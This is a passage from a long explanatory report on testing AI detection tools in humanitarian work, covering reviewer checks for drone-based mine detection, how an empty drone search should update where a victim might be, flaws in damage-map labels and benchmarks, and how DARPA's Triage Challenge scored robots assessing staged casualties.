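The surest protection against automation bias is to have the reviewer search the image and record the result before seeing the software's marks. The team can then follow up anything that either found. At ten seconds per image, a fresh search of the million images that Norwegian People's Aid had processed by October 2025 would take about 2,800 hours. A team without that much time could limit these searches to land it proposes to cancel, where no later stage would correct a miss.

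A second look by the same person helps with some misses but not others. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed people the same displays of letters twice and asked them to find a T among Ls. When the letters were clear, people missed the same T twice about as often as expected by chance, so a second look would recover most misses. When the letters were faint and the background was noisy, people missed some Ts repeatedly.

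In a follow-up by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), also called *Errors in visual search*, putting yellow squares around every letter, whether T or L, reduced misses of the faintest targets. Drone software could mark every object of about the right size, including those it classifies as harmless, and leave the judgement to the reviewer. This would not help with a mine that the software failed to mark at all.

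Hidden test targets can keep reviewers alert and measure how many targets they miss. Airport scanners already project images of weapons into passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that adding extra targets with feedback helped people find more of the real ones. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The improvement seemed to come from people expecting more targets, not from the feedback.

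In another experiment, people searched for two kinds of target but saw only one kind in the tests. They did not get better at detecting the other kind. A demining team that hides only PFM-1s among its images may therefore not improve detection of other mines. Test targets also do not replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

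The evidence for rotating reviewers is less direct. In a 60-person experiment, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If this also applies to drone images, short shifts and regular changes of task should help. A team could check by comparing how many hidden targets its reviewers find early and late in a shift.

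Finally, reviewers can search a random sample of the images that the software left unmarked, which is much cheaper than searching the ground. Suppose a reviewer searches 10,000 of 100,000 such images, which takes about 28 hours at ten seconds each, and finds four mines, each in a different image. Scaling up gives an estimate of 40 images with a missed mine among the 100,000.

That estimate is too low, because the reviewer misses mines too, especially those that were hard for the software. In the mammography data, radiologists found 83% of all cancers but only 63% of those the AI had missed. If the reviewer also finds 63% of the mines the software missed, the estimate rises to about 63 images. Because it is based on only four finds, the true number could be from about 17 to 160. To measure the reviewer's rate, the team needs hidden test images with mines that the software missed, because images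 with easier mines would overstate that rate.

The reviewer also shouldn't know that the software found nothing in these images. The team can mix them with images in which the software did report a mine, after removing its marks. Targets then come up more often, and the reviewer can't assume that an image is clear because the software found nothing in it.

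## What does an empty result prove in a disaster search?

A drone flies over a collapsed district and its software reports finding nobody. The coordinator must decide whether to search the district again or send the crews elsewhere. The decision depends on how likely it was that a victim was there, and how likely the drone was to find a victim if there was one.

### The update after an empty search

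Search theory began in the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and others in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group looked for efficient ways to find hostile submarines, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). The US Coast Guard has used it in planning software since 1974 (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, 2019). The software calculates the probability that a missing person or vessel is in each possible location, and planners use the result to decide where to search.

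The probability of area is the chance that the victim is in a given area. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Theory of Search* calls it the probability of containment. Multiplying it by the probability of detection gives the probability of success, the chance that a search of that area will find the victim.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a missing woman is in district A, and a drone would find her there 80% of the time. The probability of success is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. If the drone finds nobody, either she is in A and the drone missed her (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) or she is somewhere else (0.40). The chance that she is in A is now the first number as a share of the total:

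0.12 / (0.12 + 0.40) = 23%

In general, if P is the probability of area and D the probability of detection, an empty search changes P to

P(1 − D) / [P(1 − D) + (1 − P)]

If the drone's true detection rate is only 40%, the same empty search leaves a 0.36 / 0.76 = 47% probability that the woman is in A. A coordinator who trusts an inflated test score of 80% will think she is about half as likely to be there as she really is.

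Suppose the other 40% is split equally between districts B and C. The coordinator can fly the drone again or send a dog team, which finds 60% of victims whether or not a drone can see them. This table gives the chance that each next step will find the woman. In the last column, the drone finds 40% of victims, because half are under rubble, where its camera can't see them, and it finds 80% of the rest.

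| Next step | What the coordinator calculates (80%) | True rate 40%, misses random | True rate 40%, half the victims under rubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over A again | 18% | 19% | 6% |
| Drone over B | 31% | 11% | 11% |
| Dog team in A | 14% | 28% | 28% |
| Dog team in B | 23% | 16% | 16% |

The coordinator will send the dogs to B, where they have a 16% chance of finding her, compared with 28% in A. The best use of the drone depends on why it misses people. If its misses are random, perhaps because of passing glare, it should search A again. If rubble causes most of them, it should search elsewhere and leave A to the dogs.

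The search for Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, raised the same problem. After two years without success, investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to map the wreck's probable locations, taking the earlier searches into account (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). Searchers using the map found the wreck within a week of undersea searching.

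One of the earlier searches for AF 447 had listened for the aircraft's underwater beacons and heard nothing. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), that search would very probably have detected working beacons. A correct update of the wreck's likely location therefore has to allow both for the searchers having missed working beacons and for the beacons having failed. A planner who assumes the beacons were working will rule out the stretch of seabed where the wreck lies.

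### From a test score to a detection rate

Search planners traditionally describe a sensor by its sweep width. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Evaluating Search Effectiveness* defines this as the width of a strip in which the sensor misses as many objects as it detects outside the strip. A sensor that detects objects unreliably over a long range can have the same sweep width as one that detects every object within a short range.

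Koopman's formula for a search along random tracks converts sweep width into a probability of detection. If W is the sweep width, L the length of the tracks and A the size of the area, then

D = 1 − e^(−WL/A)

A drone with a sweep width of 50 m that flies 20 km of random tracks over 1 km² has a 63% chance of detecting a victim there. If the sweep width is really 25 m, the chance is 39%. Evenly spaced tracks give a higher chance because they overlap less.

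Measuring sweep width takes many flights over people in known positions, and the Coast Guard's slides call the traditional method exceptionally resource-intensive. They also say planners lack an adequate way to evaluate AI object detection. A coordinator may therefore have only a recall figure from a set of photographs.

Recall is only one factor in the probability of detection. Suppose a drone photographs 95% of an area, 60% of victims there would be visible from above, the software marks 75% of visible people, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct marks. The probability of detection is then 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 38%. Overlapping photographs can raise it by giving the software several chances to mark the same person, but they don't help find someone who isn't visible in any of them.

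### Finding people in drone images

Researchers most often test person detectors on HERIDAL, a set of high-altitude wilderness photographs, and SARD, which comes from drone videos of actors playing lost or injured people. *WiSARD* (2023) added 33,786 colour and 22,156 thermal images from wilderness flights, and *NOMAD* (2023) focuses on partly hidden people. HIT-UAV contains 2,898 thermal images with 12,312 labelled people.

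Some published splits of these collections make detectors look better than they are. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, a company-funded study, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that 66 of the 103 test images in one redistributed version of HERIDAL were exact copies of training images. In HIT-UAV, every apparent recording session had images in both the training and test sets. A small detector found 32.7% of people with this split but 12.3% when the researchers withheld whole sessions. They treat the comparison as exploratory because they had tuned part of the detector on some of the withheld images.

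A larger standard detector, YOLO11n, did much better, finding 54.5% of people in withheld thermal sessions. It found 45.1% in HERIDAL photographs from 15 new locations. The researchers had set its alarm threshold at another location to allow 0.5 false alarms per image, but it produced 0.87. In an earlier run, it produced more than three times the target.

A second program on the ground rescored the 16 most promising details from each image, which raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%. It still produced 0.64 false alarms per image, or about 77 a minute at two images per second, although one rock may have caused many of them.

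Venkat and Anjali also filmed volunteers at a site that the detectors had never seen. When a person in red walked along bright gravel, the best YOLO11n set-up ranked the walker among its 16 strongest candidates in 92% of the images from 117 m. For a motionless person in ordinary earth-toned clothes, the figure was 0 to 7.5% from 60 m and above. That person lay in the open, sat by a tree or was half under branches. A bright vest raised the figure to as much as 100% at 90 m. The clips show only one or two people at a single site, and height, pose and cover changed together. Still, an injured hiker is more likely to resemble the motionless person than the walker.

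Thermal cameras don't depend on the colour of clothes, but they may miss people in insulated clothing and people who have died, as *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) points out.

Bad visibility can also make a search almost worthless. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, whose detectors found nobody in dim light, also simulated the dust that follows a building collapse. Their three detectors found 75–79% of people in clear HERIDAL images and 7–10% in the thickest dust. The table below applies the update formula to these results, treating each share as the probability of detection for a whole search.

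| Test condition | Share of people found | Chance that the victim is in the area after an empty search (60% before) |
|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL, clear images | 75–79% | 24–28% |
| HERIDAL, new locations (YOLO11n) | 45% | 45% |
| HERIDAL, thick simulated dust | 7–10% | 57–58% |
| Motionless person in earth tones, 60 m and above | 0–7.5% | 58–60% |
| HERIDAL, simulated dim dusk | 0% | 60% |

The coordinator receives the same report of an empty area in all five cases. A drone can measure the light around it, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest detecting such conditions during the flight. The search map could then mark a district as unsearched if the drone flew over it at dusk.

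Some methods work much better for people under trees. Airborne optical sectioning combines thermal images taken along a flight path, which blurs the leaves and makes the ground beneath them visible. Venkat and Anjali cite a 2021 study in which a drone using this method found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert. That result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 77% to 97%. But the drone flew only 35 m up, at about walking pace, and covered about six hectares in eight flights. The method also works only if people are warmer than their surroundings and stay still.

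### A red helmet on Monviso

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber, disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841 m peak in the Italian Alps. Months of searching on foot and from the air found nothing. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that clues from Ivaldo's phone narrowed the search to 183 hectares of the north face. On 29 July 2025, drones took 2,600 photographs there in five hours. Software analysed them in an afternoon and picked out a few red pixels.

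The pixels showed Ivaldo's helmet. In NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, drone pilot Saverio Isola says the team had to wait for rain and fog to clear before flying back for a closer look. They found the body on 31 July.

The software saved people from searching dangerous ground and gave a family an answer. In search theory terms, the phone raised the probability of area and the red helmet raised the probability of detection. The find doesn't show how often the software would miss a climber in a grey helmet.

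More success stories wouldn't show how often drone searches miss people. Newspapers seldom report that a drone found nobody, so ten reported finds could come from 12 searches or from 500. Even a complete list of searches wouldn't give a miss rate, since many missing people were never in the area the drone photographed. An evaluator can count a miss only if someone later finds the person inside that area and checks the stored images.

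Researchers have documented a few unsuccessful searches. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) describes the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in forested mountains. Two programs processed 18,759 video frames. One was a detector trained on the HERIDAL dataset, with 84% recall on that dataset. Venkat and Anjali report that neither program produced a useful lead, and that the detector marked bushes and rocks as people while missing members of the search team.

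The same 2023 paper contrasts this with a successful search in Poland, where the missing hiker was walking upright in the open. Wu-Murad was probably injured, and dirt and leaves may have covered her.

Rescue teams know where their own members are, so they can easily check the software by counting how many of them it marks in each flight. Searchers are usually upright, moving and brightly dressed, so the software will probably detect them more often than it would a victim. If it misses half the searchers, the coordinator should put little weight on an empty result.

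*An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes how police in Germany searched a vast forest for a murder suspect. A research aircraft took high-resolution photographs, but dense vegetation hid small clues and automated analysis was ineffective, so the researchers asked volunteers to search the images. When the researchers later tested programs that look for unusual colours and shapes, fewer than one in 28 detections was correct.

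### Damage maps during the 2024 hurricanes

After an earthquake or a hurricane, the coordinator often uses a map of damaged buildings to make the first estimate of where victims are. An error in the map therefore changes the probability of area before any crew starts searching.

Robin Murphy's group at Texas A&M University built software that labels building damage in drone images, and Florida used it during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes this as the first operational use of such software in federally declared disasters. The software assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and researchers inspected the results before passing them on.

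In an earlier test on four disasters absent from its training data, the software had a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each level of damage, so rare levels count as much as common ones. The 91 emergency workers who trained to use the software asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model.

Some problems in the field would not appear in a test on good images. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight over Dekle Beach, Florida, where the crew sent a reduced-resolution image, at 25.3 cm per pixel, because the data connection was weak. The researchers judged the software's output invalid and withheld it. When they later ran the software on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the labels changed.

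The software also needs an outline of each building, which it takes from an existing map. At Dekle Beach the outlines didn't line up with the image, and moving them into place changed 39.1% of the labels. The deployment paper calls this a 39.1% loss of performance, but nobody had checked the labels against the actual damage. The figure measures how unstable the output was, and some of the changed labels may have been wrong both before and after the move.

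A larger trial followed in May 2026, when drone teams in Florida and Missouri took part in a disaster exercise. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) calls the building assessment mature and reports a micro F1 of 0.834, which here is the share of buildings the software labelled correctly. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. If the other 289 all counted as undamaged, a program that labelled every building "no damage" would have scored about 0.90.

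The exercise was a better test of false alarms. The software marked 35.3% of the total road length as damaged, while the researchers estimated the true figure at about 5%. The causes included shadows, dark tar and misplaced road lines. Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road assessment isn't ready for use, and that exercises are a good way to test the flow of data but a poor way to test the model.

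### The next disaster

Damage models lose accuracy on new disasters, much as mine detectors do at new sites, but the problem is more severe because every disaster is new. The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, which had 46 teams in its final phase, measured this loss. The teams' software had to outline each building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed, using a photograph from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. The organisers, Chen, Huang and colleagues, first scored the teams on withheld images from disasters in the training data, and then on a Californian wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane that were not in it (*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, 2026).

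| | Familiar disasters (mAP) | New disasters (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Team with the best score on familiar disasters | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Best score on new disasters | | 0.182 |
| Organisers' basic model | 0.184 | 0.021 |

This version of mean average precision also depends on how exact the outlines are, so 0.182 doesn't mean that the winner found 18% of the damage. The columns can still be compared. Every team ranked in both phases did worse on the new disasters, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35. An agency that bought the program that ranked first on familiar disasters would have had one of the weaker programs for the next disaster.

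This is partly because a model can score well by recognising which disaster a picture shows. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) used only the disaster's name to predict which image tiles contained damage, and achieved an AUC of 0.821 in one collection and 0.715 in another. This shortcut raises scores on a random split but is useless in a new disaster, where nobody yet knows how much of the area is damaged.

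A model's errors in a new disaster can also lean towards overstating damage. One model in *Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) correctly labelled 84.5% of undamaged buildings in disasters included in its training data, but only 56.7% after a tornado in Tuscaloosa that was not included. It labelled about a third of the undamaged buildings there as slightly damaged. A coordinator using such a map would spread crews across too many buildings.

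Missed damage is more dangerous, because it lowers the priority of buildings where people may be trapped. *HASTE* (2026) presents a mapping system that its developers used after the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela. It also discusses a map of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The map didn't count rubble outside a building's original outline, so it tended to miss damaged buildings. The kappa for agreement between that map and a comparable one from Google was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

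### Reference labels that disagree

Most datasets for damage models use labels that people assigned from aerial images as ground truth. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels for 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Reviewers had labelled each building on the same five-category scale, once from drone images and at least once from satellite images.

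The drone and satellite labels disagreed for at least 29% of the buildings. This is the lowest estimate because, when a building had several satellite images, the researchers chose one whose label matched the drone label if they could. When they used the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight, the labels disagreed for 32% of the buildings. Labels from different satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7.4% of the time, so ordinary inconsistency between labels explains little of the disagreement between drone and satellite labels.

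Damage generally looked milder in satellite images than in drone images. Among buildings labeled "major damage" from drone images, the satellite label was no damage or minor damage 2.4 times as often as it was "major damage". The two sources showed similar numbers of destroyed buildings, which is reassuring for finding complete collapses but not for finding people in partly collapsed houses.

The drone images show about ten times as much detail, but the drone labels may still be wrong. No overhead image shows a flooded ground floor or a cracked interior wall, and Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections to check the labels against. If each building has one correct label, at least one of the two labels is wrong for 29% of the buildings, so at least one of the sources is wrong for 14.5% or more. A model that matched that source perfectly would still have an error rate of at least 14.5%.

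Checking the labels again reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,128 labels, most of them made by high-school students. After one reviewer had checked them, a committee still changed 6.85% of the labels for drone images, 14.05% for crewed-aircraft images and 20.86% for satellite images. The committee worked from the same images, so it couldn't correct labels that missed damage the images didn't show.

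According to a National Academies study cited in the 2025 comparison, people mislabelled damage in drone images after Hurricane Laura in 2020, and repairable houses in Lake Charles, Louisiana, were demolished as a result.

Ground inspection records offer a better check. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) compared its counts of destroyed buildings with separate damage records for Hurricane Ian and two California fires, Eaton and Palisades, without adjusting the model to those events. This tests the total for each scene, where a missed building and a false alarm can cancel out. A rescue team also needs to know whether each label is right.

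### Searching inside the rubble

Once a map has directed a crew to a collapsed building, an aerial camera is of little more use. Rescuers listen with microphones, send in dogs, push cameras into gaps and sometimes use radar or small robots. NASA's FINDER radar, which detects the tiny movements of breathing and heartbeat, helped rescuers find four men under rubble in Nepal in 2015. As on Monviso, these finds don't show how often the technology misses people.

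Each method depends on a different sign of life. A microphone can't pick up an unconscious person who makes no sound, just as the searchers for Flight 447 couldn't hear a dead beacon. Radar can detect an unconscious person who is breathing, but metal in the rubble can block it and rescuers moving nearby can mask the signal. Silence from the microphone therefore makes a conscious victim less likely but barely changes the chance that there is an unconscious one.

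A robot first has to get close enough to use its sensors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed tests for response robots, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. Each test measures a single ability, using an apparatus that other laboratories can copy. Robots climb stairs, cross ramps and uneven blocks, grip objects and keep radio contact at a distance, and their operators read eye charts through the robot's camera. Evaluators record how many repetitions the robot completes and how long they take, and the buyer decides what result is good enough.

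These tests are useful for comparing robots and training operators, but the usual number of repetitions is too small to show that a robot rarely fails. A robot that crosses the blocks ten times without failing could, at 95% confidence, still fail on up to 26% of attempts.

The tests also don't combine these abilities into a probability of finding someone. Suppose a robot can enter half the gaps in a rubble pile where a victim might lie, and its operator recognises 80% of the victims in the gaps it enters. Its probability of detection for the whole pile is 40%. If there was a 60% chance that someone was inside, an empty search lowers that chance to 47%.

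Measuring that probability would require a test in which independent staff hide warm dummies in a rubble pile, including in places the robot may be unable to reach. Some of the dummies would breathe or make sounds. Crews would search without knowing how many there were, and evaluators would count unreachable dummies as misses. In a real collapse, the crew can record which gaps the robot entered, apply the update only to those gaps, and leave the rest of the pile marked as unsearched on the map.

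## How can AI triage be tested when experts disagree about the right answer?

Rescuers who reach survivors of a collapse or explosion have to decide whom to treat first. Evaluators can dig up the ground to check whether a drone missed a mine, but it is harder to establish how urgently a casualty needed treatment, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

### Triage categories and tolerated errors

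Most mass-casualty systems sort people into four colour-coded categories. Red casualties need immediate treatment to survive, yellow ones have serious injuries but can wait, and green ones have minor injuries. Black marks the dead and, in some systems, people medics can't save with the resources they have.

American responders often use a method called START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). The medic asks everyone who can walk to move to one side and tags them green. If one of the others isn't breathing, the medic opens the airway, then tags the casualty red if breathing resumes and black if it doesn't. A casualty who breathes more than 30 times a minute, has poor circulation or can't follow simple commands also gets a red tag. The rest get yellow tags.

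Suppose a program ranks 1,000 casualties, 100 of whom are critical. Its sensitivity (recall) is 90%, and its specificity, the share of non-critical casualties it ranks correctly, is 80%.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program ranks as urgent | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Program ranks lower | 10 | 720 | 730 |

The program under-triages ten critical casualties and over-triages 180 others. The American College of Surgeons, in *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient*, has long treated under-triage of up to 5% and over-triage of 25–35% as acceptable. Whether the program meets these limits depends on which totals the evaluator divides these counts by.

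| | Share of casualties in that condition | Share of casualties with that ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 10 of 100 critical (10%) | 10 of 730 ranked lower (1.4%) |
| Over-triage | 180 of 900 not critical (20%) | 180 of 270 ranked urgent (67%) |

Studies of ambulance triage usually calculate under-triage as in the first column. Many American trauma centres use a table called the Cribari matrix, which calculates it as in the second. The program misses the same ten people either way, but it fails the under-triage limit by the first method and easily passes by the second. Only the first method gives the chance that the program will rank a critical casualty too low.

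The College's limits come from routine trauma care, where a hospital can usually take in some patients who don't need its specialists. Over-triage is more dangerous when medics are scarce. If ten medics spend three minutes on each casualty, they need 81 minutes to see all 270 people the program ranks as urgent, but only 27 minutes to see the 90 who are critical. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties from Terrorist Bombings*, found that a higher proportion of the critically injured died in bombings with more over-triage. The correlation was 0.92, but it came from a small number of attacks, and a chaotic response could have caused both the over-triage and the deaths.

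### Three reference answers

To count these errors, evaluators need a reference answer for each casualty. They usually take it from a panel of experts, from the treatment the casualty received or from whether the casualty died.

In this invented example, ten casualties have severe bleeding that will kill them without treatment. Medics reach eight in time to treat them, and seven of those survive.

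| What happened | Casualties | Critical, judged by treatment? | Critical, judged by death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received treatment and survived | 7 | Yes | No |
| Received treatment and died | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Died before medics arrived | 2 | No | Yes |

Suppose ten bleeding patients all need urgent treatment, and seven survive because they get it while three die. A program that ranks all ten as urgent is right every time, but if it is scored by which patients died, it over-triaged the seven survivors. A program that ranks only the three who died as urgent would get a perfect score, yet medics who followed it would leave the other seven to bleed.

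Judging the program by who received life-saving treatment avoids most of this problem, but it counts the two people who died waiting as non-critical. Treatment also depends on the staff and supplies available, and doctors sometimes treat patients who would have recovered anyway. If doctors already use the program to decide whom to treat, the treatment records partly reflect its rankings and can make it look more accurate than it is.

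Experts can consider what would have happened without treatment, but they may lack the information they need. A panel that sees only a video of a man sitting up and talking will probably miss his internal bleeding, just as the program does. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because a three-to-two split among five experts counts as much as a unanimous decision.

A sounder reference combines all three sources. Experts can review scans, surgical notes and post-mortem findings without seeing the program's ranking. They can count anyone who needed prompt treatment as critical, whether or not that person received it or survived. Evaluators should report errors on unanimous and divided cases separately, because an error is stronger evidence of a fault in the program when the experts agreed. If all five experts agreed and the program ranked the casualty too low, that is strong evidence of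 a fault, but a ranking that matches the judgment of only two of the five is not strong evidence of one.

### How DARPA stages casualties

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) avoided much of this uncertainty by staging the injuries itself. In its Triage Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in November 2026, drones and ground robots assessed actors and mannequins with simulated wounds. Derek Paley, who led the winning team, said in Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue* that the aim was to match a human medic's assessment where there are too few medics to see everyone in the first ten minutes.

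DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) required the software to find and assess casualties without human help. Teams could pilot their robots remotely part of the time, but nobody could mark a casualty on an image or confirm the software's ranking. Robots couldn't touch anyone. Ground robots had to stay at least 2 m from casualties, and drones 1 to 10 m depending on their weight. Teams had no internet connection.

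The final began with four tests, called gates.

| Gate | Task | Minimum result for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find casualties within 15 minutes | 60% of casualties found |
| 2 | Assign a first triage category within 5 minutes | 60% correct |
| 3 | Identify injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | 60% of evacuation priorities correct |
| 4 | Measure heart and breathing rates from a distance | Both rates correct for three casualties |

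At gate 1, software counted the casualties each team had found at five-second intervals and subtracted half a point for each false report. The score was

100 × (sum of found − 0.5 × false reports at each interval) / (number of casualties × number of intervals)

with a minimum of zero. A team that found 14 of 20 casualties at once and then no more would score 70. One that found all 20 at a steady rate over the 15 minutes would score about 50. Rewarding speed makes sense when people are bleeding, but the higher score hides six people whom nobody found.

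Gate 2 used a similar formula with five categories: severe bleeding, breathing trouble, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, and dead. The formula penalized every wrong category equally, so labelling a bleeding casualty as non-urgent lost no more points than the reverse. In a group with eight urgent casualties and 12 others, a program could rank all eight too low, label the rest correctly and still reach the 60% minimum.

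The 2025 scoring had the same weakness. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams received four points for correctly reporting whether a casualty had severe bleeding and lost two for a wrong answer. If a fifth of the casualties were bleeding, a program that always answered "absent" would average 2.8 points out of four on this question while missing every bleeding casualty, and only a separate count of under-triage would reveal the failure.

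### Medics and robots together

The four best teams at the gates could go on to work with human medics if they had shown enough autonomy and built a working display for the medics' phones. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury had a set time after which the medics could no longer save them. A casualty counted as treated if a medic arrived early enough to treat the injury.

| Part of the score | Points available |
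|---|---|
| Share of casualties treated before they would have died | 20 |
| Fast and accurate location | 25 |
| Fast and accurate first triage | 25 |
| Correct evacuation priorities | 15 |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first vehicles | 15 |
| Bonus for at least 60% autonomous operation | 15 |

In DARPA's technology contest, the autonomy bonus was worth as much as treating three quarters of the people who would otherwise have died. DARPA had reason to reward progress towards autonomy, but a rescue service choosing equipment would weight the results differently.

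The rules also gave the robots a ten-minute head start, during which nobody's condition got worse. By DARPA's definition, a casualty with severe bleeding needs treatment within five minutes. In a real attack with the same delay, some of these people would die before the medics entered, so the score for casualties treated is probably too high.

The rules include no run in which medics work alone. *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Flacks, 2026) describes a responder assessing an actor at a March 2026 workshop as a benchmark for the machines. A similar comparison over the whole course, between medics with and without the robots, would show whether the robots help save more people.

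### Results from 2024 to 2026

The first event took place in Perry, Georgia, with a simulated aircraft crash, convoy ambush and battlefield. Teams had 20 to 30 minutes per course and didn't have to report where the casualties were, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*. They returned in 2025 for a simulated C-130 transport plane crash and an ambush at night, and also had to locate casualties, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*.

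| Event | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DART, 92.5 | Coordinated Robotics, 84.0 | RoboScout, 73.0 |
| 2025 | DART, 728 | RoboScout, 630 | Coordinated Robotics, 546 |

The scores aren't comparable between years because the scoring changed. In 2024, 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. For ten of the 11 teams, the published score equals the average of the team's two best runs. Leaving out the worst run is fairer to a team with one broken robot, but casualties would suffer from such a failure in the field.

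Performance also depended on the scenario. DART scored 536 at the plane crash, far ahead of the other teams, but came fourth in the night ambush with 192. UAS-DTU scored 109 at the crash and 278 in the ambush, one point behind the leader. A service that expects to work mostly in darkness would learn little from the combined ranking.

The final took place at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas, from 5 to 13 November 2026. DARPA lists RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, as the winner of the $1.5 million grand prize and DART as the runner-up. DART had won three of the four gates, and RoboScout had won the one for vital signs. UAS-DTU won the prize for the best overall gate results among teams without DARPA funding.

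*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado at an outdoor market with 54 casualties. Some lay in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, while others walked around asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

The rules called for one championship run by each of two teams, so chance may have decided which team finished first. To win the gate prizes, a team had to find at least 60% of the casualties at gate 1 and classify at least 60% correctly at gate 2, so a gate 1 winner could still have missed two casualties in five. One scenario has so few critical casualties that even a perfect result on them would put only a loose limit on the miss rate.

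### What staged casualties leave out

Written definitions give every team the same ground truth, but an answer that matches them could still lead to a patient's death. The 2026 rules define severe bleeding as active external bleeding or blood on at least four parts of the body. A man with internal bleeding who sits up and talks therefore counts as non-urgent, and a program that managed to recognise his condition would lose points.

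Head injuries pose a similar problem. For evacuation, a casualty's alertness counts as abnormal only if both speech and movement are abnormal. Someone who is confused after a blow to the head but can still walk therefore gets the lowest priority, although confusion can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. To be classed as dead, a casualty must show no visible breathing and no response. A medic using START would open the airway before classing such a casualty as dead, but a robot that isn't allowed to touch anyone can't do this.

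Actors also can't reproduce the body's response to an injury. Fake bleeding doesn't lower an actor's blood pressure, and the actor's pulse may be that of a healthy person at rest. Software could learn to recognise theatrical blood or tell skin from plastic. If mannequins play most of the dead, for example, software using a thermal camera might identify the dead by their lack of body heat, which would fail with people who have only just died.

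The definitions also don't vary with age. More than 35 breaths a minute counts as a sign of respiratory distress, but a healthy infant can breathe that fast at rest. Cameras that estimate the pulse from slight changes in skin colour tend to work less well on dark skin. An evaluator would need separate results by age and skin tone to find out which patients are most affected by the errors.

The organisers included smoke, darkness, loud noise and people under shallow rubble. They left out uncontrolled fire, extreme temperatures and hazardous materials, and could delay runs in high wind or heavy rain. A staged event can show that a system fails under known conditions, and discovering this with actors is safer than discovering it with real patients. But a good score still needs confirmation from real patients before anyone relies on the software to decide who can wait.

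### In the Moment and cases with no agreed answer

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the medical facts. Suppose a medic has time to treat only one of two casualties. Treatment would raise the first casualty's chance of survival from 5% to 35%, and the second's from 40% to 90%. Treating the second gives 0.95 expected survivors, compared with 0.75 for treating the first. A medic who gives priority to the sickest person would still treat the first.

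DARPA started a programme called In the Moment in 2022 for decisions on which experts disagree. Its researchers give trusted decision-makers difficult cases and use their responses to build a profile of what each person gives weight to. They then adjust the software to match a profile and test it on other cases, instead of comparing it with one correct answer. The programme also examines whether people would be willing to delegate such decisions to the software.

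*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios for this kind of test. They cover six attributes, including fairness, willingness to take risks and moral desert (whether a casualty's own conduct should affect the decision). The researchers prompted language models to favour or disregard an attribute, then measured how well the models' choices followed the instruction.

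This approach reveals value judgements that an ordinary accuracy score hides. If a program's stated aim is to maximise the number of survivors but it keeps choosing the sickest casualty, evaluators can detect the inconsistency without deciding which policy is right. They can also change an irrelevant detail, such as a casualty's name, and check whether the decision changes.

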